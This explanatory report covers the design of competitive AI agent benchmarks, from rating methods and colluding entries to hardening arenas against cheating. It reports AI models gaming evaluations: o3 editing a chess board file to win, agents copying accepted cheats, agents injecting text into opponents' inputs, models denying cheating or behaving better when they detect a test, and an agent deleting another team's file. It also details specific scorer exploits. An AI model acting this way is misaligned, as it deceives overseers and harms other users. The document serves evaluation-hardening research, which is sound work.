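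Another group of methods treats each task's ranking of the agents as a vote and combines the votes with a voting rule. Some of these rules are unaffected by duplicate agents, but duplicate tasks still count as extra votes. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* treats this as useful, since repeating a task gives it more weight. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* considers it a weakness when anyone can submit prompts, because a popular type of prompt would then dominate. In a tournament, every entrant is also a test for the others, so even under a rule that is unaffected by duplicate agents, duplicate entrants would still add votes.

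Ordinary Elo may be adequate when results contain few cycles. Plomecka and colleagues note that it was a reliable baseline when *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) compared rating methods by how closely they recovered a known ranking. In Game Arena, six alternative ways of combining results from the ten games changed the order of only about 20 to 31 of the 741 pairs of models.

### Total winnings or elimination

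Computer poker competitions have used two rules to rank programs from the same matches. Under the *total bankroll* rule, the program that wins the most chips over all its matches comes first. Under *instant runoff*, the organisers remove the lowest-ranked program, recalculate the standings without its matches, and repeat until one program is left.

Take three programs, one of which is very good at exploiting weak play.

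| Program | Against Exploiter | Against Solid | Against Weak | Total | Total after Weak leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiter | – | −5 | +200 | +195 | −5 |
| Solid | +5 | – | +50 | +55 | +5 |
| Weak | −200 | −50 | – | −250 | – |

Exploiter wins on total bankroll. Instant runoff eliminates Weak first, which removes the 200 chips Exploiter won from it, so Solid wins. Total bankroll therefore rewards a program for exploiting weak opponents, while instant runoff rewards it for being hard to beat.

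*2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* (2008) describes a contest in which each pair of programs played 60,000 hands. A program called GS4-Beta lost narrowly to four rivals but beat two others by margins at least three times as large as any of those losses. This record scores better under a rule that counts chips than under one that counts matches won.

In two-player limit hold'em in 2010, PULPO won on total bankroll and Rockhopper won the runoff, but neither finished in the top three under the other rule (CPRG, 2010). The University of Alberta's poker research group (CPRG) entered separate versions of its Hyperborean program in the two divisions and finished second and third. One of its developers, writing for IEEE Spectrum, described mixing a portfolio of strategies according to the estimated reward of each, which is useful when the prize depends on how much a program can win from each opponent.

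Instant runoff depends heavily on a few close matches at the end. In 2016, the organisers ran extra matches to separate the top four no-limit programs, but a software error dealt the same cards in all of them. Waugh (2016), in *ACPC 2016*, wrote that this left an effective sample of two between the top programs and invalidated the published runoff result.

Removing weak entrants doesn't solve the problem of duplicates. In the tournament with two rocks, scissors has the lowest total and leaves first. Paper then has only rocks to play against and wins.

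### Entries that help each other

Duplicates distort a ranking even when each one plays to win. The effect can be much larger when some of them lose on purpose.

In 2004, researchers held a tournament to mark the 20th anniversary of Robert Axelrod's contests in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A team from the University of Southampton entered 60 of the 223 programs.

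The Southampton programs began each match with a fixed sequence of five to ten moves so that they could recognise one another. When two of them did, the one chosen to win defected for the rest of the match while the other, which was sacrificed, cooperated. The winner got 5 points per round and the sacrificed program got 0. Against other teams' programs, the sacrificed entries defected to keep their opponents' scores down. Southampton took the first three places, and many of its other entries finished near the bottom.

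The simplest rule against this is to allow one entry per team. Leaving out matches between teammates isn't quite enough, because the sacrificed programs would still lower other teams' scores. Instant runoff would probably have helped, since the sacrificed programs would have been eliminated early and the points they gave away would no longer have counted.

A benchmark can break the one-entry rule by accident. *SWE-Duel* entered both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in more than one harness, so copies of the same model played against each other. There is no evidence that the copies cooperated, but designers can check whether the ranking changes after removing all but one entry for each model.

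### Separate scores for attack and defence

CyberArena, in which agents attack each other's services while defending their own, uses a more detailed model than Bradley-Terry. According to 机器之心, the model estimates three hidden abilities for each agent: attack, defence, and keeping the service available. It also accounts for the agent's skill with particular kinds of vulnerability, the round, the previous round's outcome, the difficulty of the challenge, and how sharply the challenge separates strong agents from weak ones.

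A very simple model of this kind would set

P(i captures j's flag) = σ(attackᵢ − defenceⱼ − difficulty).

With separate ratings for attack and defence, an agent loses less credit when a strong attacker captures its flag than when a weak one does. The ratings also show whether an agent wins by breaking in or by keeping others out. But they can't produce a cycle on their own. In this simple version, i is more likely than j to capture the other's flag exactly when attackᵢ + defenceᵢ is larger than attackⱼ + defenceⱼ, so the comparison still depends on one number per agent. To represent cycles, a model needs other terms, such as skills that vary by type of vulnerability.

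Playing all 66 pairs of agents on each of the 40 challenges would have required 2,640 matches. The researchers started with 48 calibration matches and then ran batches of 24, each chosen for how much information it would add. After every batch, they re-estimated the agents' abilities using a Laplace approximation, which treats the remaining uncertainty as a bell curve around the best estimate. The ranking uses 466 valid matches. Two agents joined late, Gemini 3.7 Flash in batch 15 and Claude Opus 5 in batch 18, and their positions soon settled.

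Matches are chosen this way because close ones give more information about the players' relative strength. In the Bradley-Terry model, a match adds information in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a given player wins. An even match contributes 0.25, while one with a 95% favourite contributes 0.0475, about a fifth as much.

Game Arena uses a simpler rule. For each pair of models, it calculates the confidence that the higher-rated one is stronger, and starts to reduce the number of planned matches once this passes 95%. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other played 96% of their planned matches, compared with 16% for pairs at least 500 points apart. Across the eight two-player games, the rule reduced the number of matches by 61.9%. When Plomecka and colleagues applied it to the results of a complete chess tournament, 1,462 of the 6,120 games were enough to produce almost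 the same ranking.

This saving relies partly on indirect evidence. If A beats B and B beats C, the fit needs fewer matches to rank A above C. In a game with strong cycles, that ranking could be wrong, and the rule might stop scheduling the matches that would reveal the error. Designers can guard against this by requiring a minimum number of matches between every pair.

As a check, CyberArena also ranks the agents with a Bradley-Terry model. The two rankings have a Kendall's tau of 0.85, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. With 12 agents and no ties, about five of the 66 pairs are ordered differently. These include the top pair, with GPT-5.6 Sol first on CyberArena's score and Opus 5 first under Bradley-Terry.

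This swap in rank resembles the difference between the poker rules. Opus 5 won slightly more of its matches (86% against 83%), while GPT-5.6 Sol had the higher expected score. In their direct matches, Opus 5 won three, lost two and drew three. Bradley-Terry counts only who won, but CyberArena's score also counts flags and availability. The difference at the top isn't statistically significant (p = 0.41), so neither ranking establishes which agent is better.

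### Fixed opponents as a reference point

All these scores are relative. In Game Arena, Gemini 4 Carbon leads Gemini 4 Argon by 63 points, so it should win about 59% of their games. The gap doesn't measure how well either model plays by human standards. The top-rated model in *CodeClash*, for example, lost every round to the human-written bot gigachad.

Relative scores are also poor at showing progress. *CodeClash* fixes the average rating at 1200, so if every model improved by the same amount, no rating would change. Conversely, if a ninth model joined and played 400 points below the average of the other eight, those eight would each gain 44 points without having improved. *机器之心* points out that a contest between agents can't saturate in the way a fixed test can, because opponents get stronger too. A CyberArena score of 78.6 could therefore stand for very different levels of skill from one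 year to the next.

Designers can make scores more comparable by keeping some opponents unchanged as *anchors*. Game Arena fixes the average rating of a set of unchanged baseline models, so new models can't shift the zero point of the scale. Individual ratings can still change. GPT-5.5 led the first release with 310.6 points but had 283.6 after 16 more models joined. The new opponents may have exposed weaknesses that the old ones didn't. If GPT-5.5 was one of the eight models that Game Arena re-evaluated in an updated harness, the software change could also have caused the drop.

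The most direct measure of progress is the win rate against the anchors. If a 2026 agent beats a frozen program in 40% of games and its successor beats the same program in 70% under the same conditions, the successor is better against that program, regardless of which other agents have entered. Anchors written by people also link the results to human skill, as the *CodeClash* ladders attempt to do.

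An anchor helps measure an agent's strength only if either side could win. When one side wins every game, the Bradley-Terry fit cannot give a finite estimate of the rating gap, because a larger gap always makes the results slightly more probable. A benchmark therefore needs anchors at several skill levels, and stronger ones as agents improve. The new anchors should be introduced while the old ones still win some games and lose others, so that matches against both can connect the old scale to the new one.

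Anchors should differ in style as well. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), which trained teams of agents to play simulated football, used Nash averaging to choose evaluation opponents from ten earlier teams. Only three received any weight, and their results against one another were non-transitive. A single anchor would have favoured new teams whose style happened to work well against it.

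Anchors also have to remain available. Game Arena retired six models in October 2026, before some newer ones could play them, whereas a program stored with the benchmark can run for as long as its arena does. Some anchors should stay hidden until scoring, so that agents can't prepare solutions tailored to beating them.

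## Gaining score outside the intended contest

A rating method counts a win the same whether the agent's program played better, crashed the opponent's program, or changed the file where the arena stored the result. Evaluators therefore have to look at how the agent won to judge what its score means.

### Four targets

| Target | Weak point | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's strategy | A habit that a rival can predict | stone.red bombs every fourth address |
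| The opponent's program | A bug that a legal move can trigger | A tic-tac-toe program runs out of memory when a move is very far away |
| The match engine | Data that the engine relies on and a player can change | Chess software reads the position from a file that the player can edit |
| The scorer | Evidence of success that an agent can fake | A test script reports a pass after the agent has rewritten it |

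Exploiting the opponent's strategy is the purpose of the contest, while tampering with the match engine or the scorer is reward hacking under almost any rules. Exploiting bugs in the opponent's program is harder to classify.

An early case occurred in 1997, when a graduate AI class taught by Risto Miikkulainen at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes an entry produced by evolutionary search, which varies programs and keeps the ones that score well. The entry's move encoding let it pick squares enormously far from the rest of the game, and the search found that doing so right away won many matches. The rival programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

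Nobody planned this trick, and the search had no information about its rivals' memory. The distant move was legal on an infinite board. The fault lay in the rival programs, which stored all the empty space between the pieces. But the wins are poor evidence of skill at tic-tac-toe, because the same move would have wasted a turn against a rival that stored only the occupied squares.

### Where the line falls

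A practical test is to imagine replaying the match with the same programs on both sides, but with an arena and scorer that implement the stated rules correctly. If the gain disappears, it came from outside the contest.

The tic-tac-toe wins pass this test as long as a crash forfeits the match under the rules. If a crash led to a replay instead, the same move would gain nothing. An edited copy of stone.red fails the test because a correct arena would run the original file.

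Whether disabling an opponent's program counts as cheating depends on the game. In Core War, destroying the rival's running program is the aim, and a correct simulator would award the same win. A chess player is supposed to win through moves on the board, so crashing the opponent's program is a foul. Even Core War permits attacks only within the shared memory, not on the simulator itself. CyberArena similarly lets agents break into each other's live services but not into the machines on which their rivals work.

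Whether an exploit wins can also depend on small differences in the rules. The adversary that got KataGo to pass too early won under computer rules. Under the usual human rules, where players agree on which stones are dead before they count, KataGo would have won those games. The adversary's wins were legal, but computer rules were the wrong choice for testing Go as people play it.

The test can't settle cases that the rules don't cover. One example is the warrior that used P-space to learn across rounds, where the dispute was over whether memory should survive between rounds at all. The test also can't detect rules that reward the wrong thing, so colluding entries that play only legal moves would pass. In both cases, the designer has to decide what the contest should measure and write the rule down.

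The test also does not establish intent. If a program triggers a bug in the arena by accident, its score is still wrong. Evaluators need evidence of intent only if they want to draw conclusions about the model that wrote the program.

### Models told to beat a strong chess engine

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, tested what agents do when they have almost no chance of winning honestly. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told language models to win as Black against Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human. The agents had command-line access to the files that ran the game. The match software relied on a stored copy of the position that the player could change, so an agent could give itself a winning position without playing for it.

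OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of runs and o1-preview in 36%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), DeepSeek R1 also hacked without prompting, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried similar workarounds only after a hint that normal play would not succeed.

The prompt told the model to win, described the engine as powerful and suggested taking a look around, but didn't tell the model to play fair. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* argues that this design forces a model to give up either honesty or the goal. If so, the 88% measures how o3 resolves a conflict the experimenters created, and is not a reliable guide to the rate in an ordinary game.

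A rerun with Palisade's software added one sentence at a time to the original prompt to test the effect of its wording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the records of the runs. Each cell in the table gives the share of runs in which the model at least attempted a hack, then the share in which it only planned or hinted at one.

| Sentence added to the prompt | o3 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% / 10% | 16% / 22% |
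| A request not to cheat | 12% / 24% | 0% / 0% |
| A request not to modify the board | 25% / 40% | 4% / 13% |
| A request not to manipulate the environment | 16% / 39% | 2% / 2% |
| A request to win at all costs | 76% / 22% | 41% / 39% |

The prompt's wording clearly matters, since a short, direct request not to cheat cut o3's rate of attempted hacks from 72% to 12%. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because o3 still made some attempts after that request, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 made none when facing the same engine under the original prompt. Telling o3 to win at all costs barely changed the 72% rate, perhaps because it already treated the original request that way.

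Later experiments with other tasks and newer models also found that instructions reduce cheating without ending it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found exploits by models from every frontier AI company. Reinforcement learning for reasoning increased the rate of exploits substantially, and so did higher reasoning effort. In most of the test environments, at least one model had a low rate, so those tasks didn't force models to cheat. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the behaviour came from exploits that were rewarded in training and how much came from the general reasoning style that this training produces.

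Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 records. Under the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated on tasks they passed, and warnings made four models cheat more. Models also shifted from looking up solutions online to probing the evaluation's infrastructure. Similarly, in the chess rerun, o3 cheated more often when the prompt banned one kind of tampering than when it made a general request.

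### How often agents cheat

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, June 2025) reported that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated in every run. METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, suggested that the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because agents could see the scoring code. The model is now well over a year old, but the gap between the two results is a good reason to distrust any single cheating rate.

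The security company Gray Swan launched the broadest current comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. The tracker tests each of 20 models on 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) adds figures for several other models and explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, undermining the purpose of the task and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file another team was using.

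| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be luck, but small differences between models are less reliable. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, which is within the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 (1.2% to 7.8%).

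The two Claude models that Gray Swan has tied differ on another test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports preliminary results from a benchmark of situations that tempt models to cheat, with cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5. In one environment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the researcher added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. A low rate may therefore partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test, in which case the model could cheat more often in ordinary use.

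The audit method also affects how much cheating is found. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of passes under the ordinary prompt, while the US standards agency NIST had found it in 0.3% of logs from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. The different denominators alone are unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap.

Evaluators can't close such gaps by asking the agent whether it cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes UK AI Security Institute tests in which all five frontier models cheated on cyber tasks and most would not admit it when asked.

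Designers cannot use any of these rates to predict how often an agent will cheat in a match, because the rates come mainly from tasks without an opponent. A model's rate also depends on which flaws it can exploit and whether it can succeed honestly.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents in a group may also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong visible test, which correct code always failed. The instructions banned tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and report a task they couldn't complete. But an automatic check accepted any code that passed the visible tests.

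Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code and see what the check had accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This has two plausible reasons. An accepted cheat suggests that cheating is allowed, and it shows a method that works. Vaid's experiments support both. When lone agents read a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing an example. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. But when an AI reviewer checked the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

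The effect varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 cheated in 9% of cases when the record contained no accepted cheat and in 86% when it contained one. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. The timing of warnings matters. In a separate experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record already labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

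In Vaid's experiment, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the neighbours' influence, because agents late in the experiment had more cheating neighbours and had also seen more honest code fail. In another experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail led 14% of agents to cheat, while none cheated when the record was empty. Cheating also did not always persist, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem.

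Tournaments often publish the kind of record through which cheating spread in these experiments. In *CATArena*, for example, every agent receives the leaderboard and all the other agents' code between rounds, so a winning cheat would appear next to its high score. Vaid studied teammates on problems with no honest way to pass, so the 94% figure does not predict what rivals would do when they can still win by playing better.

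Agents may cooperate to cheat even in an evaluation that is supposed to keep them apart. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test coordinated an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored, according to METR's report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

### An opponent adds software to attack

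An opponent prevents some cheating. An agent can pass a fixed test by storing the expected answers, but it can't store a fixed list of answers to an opponent that responds to its moves, so a weak program loses even if it would have done well on a familiar set of tests.

Scorers are easy to get wrong, and *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight recurring kinds of flaw. A match also gives an agent more software to tamper with than a fixed test does, because it has to run the opponent, store the opponent's code or instructions, and pass moves between the two sides.

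In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use such openings. They gave the agent a small simulated file system in eight two-player text games, including Battleship, a blind auction and several negotiations. One file exposed the opponent's private instructions. Another let the agent add text to the opponent's input on every turn. Because the researchers had planted both flaws, the software could record each use without a judge.

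Across 12 models, agents read the opponent's instructions in an average of 17.5% of runs and tried to change its input in 3.8%. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and o3, did neither. GLM-5.1 read the instructions in 60% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to change the opponent's input in 31.4% of runs, which accounts for more than two-thirds of the 3.8% average. The percentages are consistent with about 35 runs per model, each with three games, so a single run would be about 2.9%.

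Reading the file is less clearly an offence than writing text for the opponent to receive. The prompt told agents to follow the rules of the game but didn't mention the files, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open one out of curiosity. Writing to the opponent is harder to explain that way. Any advantage from reading the file would still fail the replay test, because a correct arena would not leak the opponent's instructions.

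A stronger opponent may even make cheating more attractive. An agent that cared only about winning would cheat whenever an undetected cheat was more likely to succeed than honest play. A stronger opponent lowers the agent's chance of winning honestly but doesn't change the chance that a cheat succeeds, because a flaw in the match engine works equally well against any opponent. If a cheat had a 20% chance of working unnoticed, such an agent would play fairly against a rival it beats 60% of the time and cheat against Stockfish.

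The evidence that models cheat more against stronger opponents is indirect. Roth and colleagues found that most of the models they tested cheated more in three single-player puzzles as the puzzles became harder, for instance when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. In two-player games, however, describing the opponent in the prompt as very weak or very capable made little difference to how much the models cheated. Each model was playing against a copy of itself and only the description changed, so the experiment doesn't show how a stronger opponent would affect cheating.

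A tournament with many rounds also gives agents time to find a cheat, and any notes they keep could let them reuse it in later rounds. When three models played series of ten Wordle games and remembered the earlier ones, they often took several games to find the planted answer, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again.

Cheating in a benchmark without opponents inflates only the cheater's score, but cheating in a match also takes a win from an honest opponent. That lowers the opponent's rating and can change how other entrants rank. If an agent wrote the opponent's code and revises it between rounds, the agent may then spend the next round fixing a strategy that had nothing wrong with it.

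## Making the scorer and the arena hard to cheat

*Hardening* means changing a scorer or an arena so that known ways of cheating no longer earn credit while honest solutions still pass. The second condition matters as much as the first, because a scorer that rejects every solution prevents cheating but is useless. Designers can harden a benchmark before release by separating its parts and attacking it themselves. After release, they can review what agents did in each run.

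### Keeping the agent, the programs and the scorer apart

The most important safeguard is to run each part of a match in its own container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. A match between two agents' programs needs a container for each agent's workspace, one for each submitted program, and one for the match engine and scorer. Only moves and results should pass between the programs and the engine. A program that shares a container with the engine may be able to rewrite the engine, read the opponent's code, or leave behind something that changes a later game.

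Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, go further and assume that the agent's code has taken over the environment where it runs. In their system, SplitBench, that environment receives test inputs and returns outputs but never holds the expected answers. A separate program compares the outputs with the answers and decides the result, so the agent can't pass by falsely reporting success.

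SplitBench also starts each test in a fresh environment, because code run in one test could otherwise tamper with the next. In one Terminal-Bench task, for example, the agent has to write a program that works in both Python and C. The original tests run the Python side first, in the same environment as the C side, so the Python side can replace the compiled C program with one that prints the right answer. An arena that plays 1,000 games in one container gives a program a similar opportunity to tamper with the environment between games.

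Houlamy and colleagues used coding agents to convert 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, a collection of long software tasks, at a median cost of about $10 per task. They then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to pass the converted tasks without solving them, and let it read the scoring code but not the answers. It succeeded in 42 of 168 completed attempts. Of these, 33 used weak tests that came with the original task, and none used a flaw in SplitBench. In one task, the agent has to count the tokens in a dataset, but the test only checks that the right number appears somewhere in a file, so a file listing every number below ten million passed.

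Across the whole campaign, at least 34 of the 180 tasks accepted unsolved work because their own tests were too weak. Separation protects a result from tampering, but it doesn't fix weak tests. SplitBench also can't yet score tasks in which the agent must leave a service running, so it wouldn't work for a contest like CyberArena.

Isolation can also fail unnoticed. An audit of *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) found that agents could read files outside their workspace, including hidden solutions, which invalidated the first run. The benchmark's software now records a failure if the isolated container is unavailable, instead of running the agent without one. Programs that an agent leaves running can also alter the tests when these arrive, so the scoring software of *Multi-step SWE* (2026) ends all the agent's processes before it computes the score.

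### Controlling the match

Before scoring, the arena should replace the opponents' programs, the maps and the engine with clean copies, so it never runs a version of stone.red that an agent has edited. *GPUPhysBench* (2026), in which agents write physics simulations for graphics processors, applies the same idea to a fixed test. Its software restores the protected parts of the starter code and rebuilds the submission in a clean folder, ignoring anything the agent compiled.

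Copying only the files that the agent was allowed to write is safer than restoring a list of protected files, because the list may be incomplete. Wang and colleagues found this problem in the coding benchmark SWE-bench. Its scorer resets the known test files but leaves new files in place, so an agent can add a configuration file that the test software loads automatically and that marks every test as passed.

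Hiding the opponents stops an agent from editing them, copying them or preparing a stored answer to them. The designers may also have to hide the game's name. An early set-up for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, exposed enough for an agent to identify the game, look it up online, or start a second copy for unscored practice. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) discarded all results from the versions that exposed this information and removed the name from everything the agent could see. Rotating the hidden opponents adds some protection because what an agent or its developer learned from earlier scored matches goes out of date.

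A random seed is the number from which software generates its random choices. Using a new seed for each run keeps an agent from preparing for particular starting positions or cards. SplitBench generates random test inputs from a secret seed, so an agent can't predict them even if it has read all the scoring code.

The arena has to enforce time limits from outside the program because a program can tamper with any clock it can reach. In KernelBench, where agents try to write fast code for graphics processors, the scorer used a Python timing function that the submitted code could replace, so a slow program could appear infinitely fast. *Multi-step SWE* avoids this by building its own timing software and confirming that it times the function the program actually uses.

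Limits on each program's memory and processor time also protect the opponent. Without them, a program could take so much of a shared machine's memory or processor time that its rival ran out of time. The contest platform in *Online Submission and Evaluation System Design for Competition Operations* (2025) uses the container to set these limits and to restrict disk space and internet access. Organisers need to check that entrants haven't changed the limits. According to Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, from April 2026, one submission altered them, and its developer said it hadn't known that this was cheating.

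Invalid programs should forfeit, as they do in *CodeClash*. If they led to a replay or a draw, an author who expected to lose could avoid the loss by submitting a program that doesn't run. SplitBench treats crashes, timeouts and malformed outputs as failures, and voids an attempt only when the container system itself breaks down. By contrast, the original scorer for one DeepSWE task counted crashed tests as passed.

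A forfeit rule also rewards a program for crashing its opponent, as in the 1997 tic-tac-toe tournament. The arena can make this harder by checking the size and format of every move before passing it on, though a legal move may still trigger a bug.

Finally, the scorer has to check that a program still does its normal job, as CyberArena's availability check does for network services. The original scorer for a Terminal-Bench task about repairing a security hole had no such check, and it accepted a submission that deleted the vulnerable file.

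### What secrecy costs

Hidden opponents make results harder to reproduce and check, because other researchers can't rerun the matches or look for mistakes in the opponents' code. If the opponents also rotate, scores from March and September may come from matches against different opponents.

Designers can limit this drawback by keeping as little secret as possible. SplitBench needs to hide only the test data and the seed. When Opus 5.5 had just a description of the design, it passed 16% of completed attempts without solving the task, compared with 25% when it could read the scoring code. The effect of publishing the code is uncertain, because the model's own safeguards stopped 41 attempts when it had only the description and 12 when it could read the code. Published code also needs careful checking, because in one converted task the attacker found the answer in a comment in the scoring code.

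Some secrets can be temporary. An arena can publish each seed after scoring so that others can replay the match exactly. It can also release old opponents when it retires them. If it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each hidden opponent in advance, outsiders can later confirm that nobody changed the program. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, recommends releasing full records for a representative subset of tasks and holding back the rest.

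### Auditing with BenchJack

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues released BenchJack, a three-stage system that directs a coding agent to look for flaws in a benchmark.

1. *Reconnaissance* maps how the benchmark runs, how it calculates scores, and where data from the agent enters the scorer.
2. The *flaw scan* searches the code for eight kinds of flaw, with help from conventional code-checking tools.
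3. *Exploit construction* produces a working attack and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. The attack may use only information and actions that a model would have in a normal run.

The last stage separates real flaws from code that looks suspicious but is harmless. The table lists the eight kinds, with a hypothetical example of each in an arena.

| Kind of flaw | What goes wrong | Example in an arena |
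|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scorer share an environment | A program can edit the match engine |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the solution | A hidden opponent's code is on the agent's disk |
| Remote code execution | The scorer runs the agent's text as code | The engine executes a command inside a move |
| Injection into a model judge | The judge treats the agent's text as instructions | A program's output tells the judge who won |
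| Weak string matching | An answer gets credit for containing certain words | A program prints the line that announces a winner |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scorer skips a check or mishandles an error | A crash counts as a draw |
| Trust in untrusted output | The scorer accepts a result that the agent could have written | Each program reports its own score |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access it doesn't need | A program can use the internet during a match |

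Wang and colleagues also turned these into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions. One of the easiest checks is to run an agent that submits nothing, since any task that scores it above zero has a flaw. An arena's designers can similarly enter a program that does nothing.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or the entire benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of the damage. The attacks relied on a close reading of each benchmark's code, and they don't show that any model's published score came from cheating.

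Repairing the benchmarks was harder than finding the flaws. After a coding agent patched each benchmark, the original attacks rarely worked. But when BenchJack audited the patched versions, the number of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four of them. Terminal-Bench and the widely used SWE-bench Verified remained highly vulnerable. Wang and colleagues blame basic design choices, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same place, which a patch to the code can't undo.

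They continued with the four benchmarks that had responded well: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Within three rounds of patching and new attacks, the share of hackable tasks fell from nearly 100% to below 10%, and it reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld. These four had the best designs to begin with, so the result doesn't carry over to the other six. BenchJack was the only attacker in these rounds, and a different one might have found more flaws, as a new attacker did after KataGo's nine rounds of defence.

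### The hacker-fixer loop

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (June 2026), Zhong, Segal and colleagues audited 1,968 command-line tasks from five collections. They told three models, which couldn't see the scorer, to pass each task without solving it. At least one cheat worked on 323 tasks (16%). A judge model separated cheats from honest solutions, and people who checked 49 of the affected tasks found no honest solutions mislabeled as cheats.

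In Terminal-Bench 2.0, this audit found 13 hackable tasks out of 89, while BenchJack could hack nearly all of them. BenchJack read the benchmark's code and built one attack on software that the tasks share, but the audit's attackers had to find each weakness by trial and error. A follow-up paper, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), reports the same 3,632 successful cheats but counts 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860 (22%), including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The two papers' figures match for the largest collection, so they must differ in how they count tasks from the overlapping Terminal-Bench collections. The audit's figure of 16% is the more cautious of the two.

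To repair such tasks automatically, Zhong and colleagues built a loop with three agents. First, a *solver* tries the unchanged task honestly up to four times, and they discard the task if every attempt fails. The loop then repeats three steps up to ten times.

1. A *hacker* tries to earn full credit without solving the task. It has three attempts, and each later attempt starts with a summary of the failures before it. If all three fail, the loop ends.
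2. A *fixer* reads the record of the successful cheat and edits a copy of the scorer to block it. If the hacker has really solved the task, the fixer can say so and change nothing.
3. The solver tries the task honestly against the edited scorer. If it passes, the edit stays. If it fails, the loop discards the edit and gives the fixer the record of the failure.

Without the solver, the other two agents could reach a perfect result by making the task impossible. The hacker would fail, but nothing in the loop would show that honest agents would fail too.

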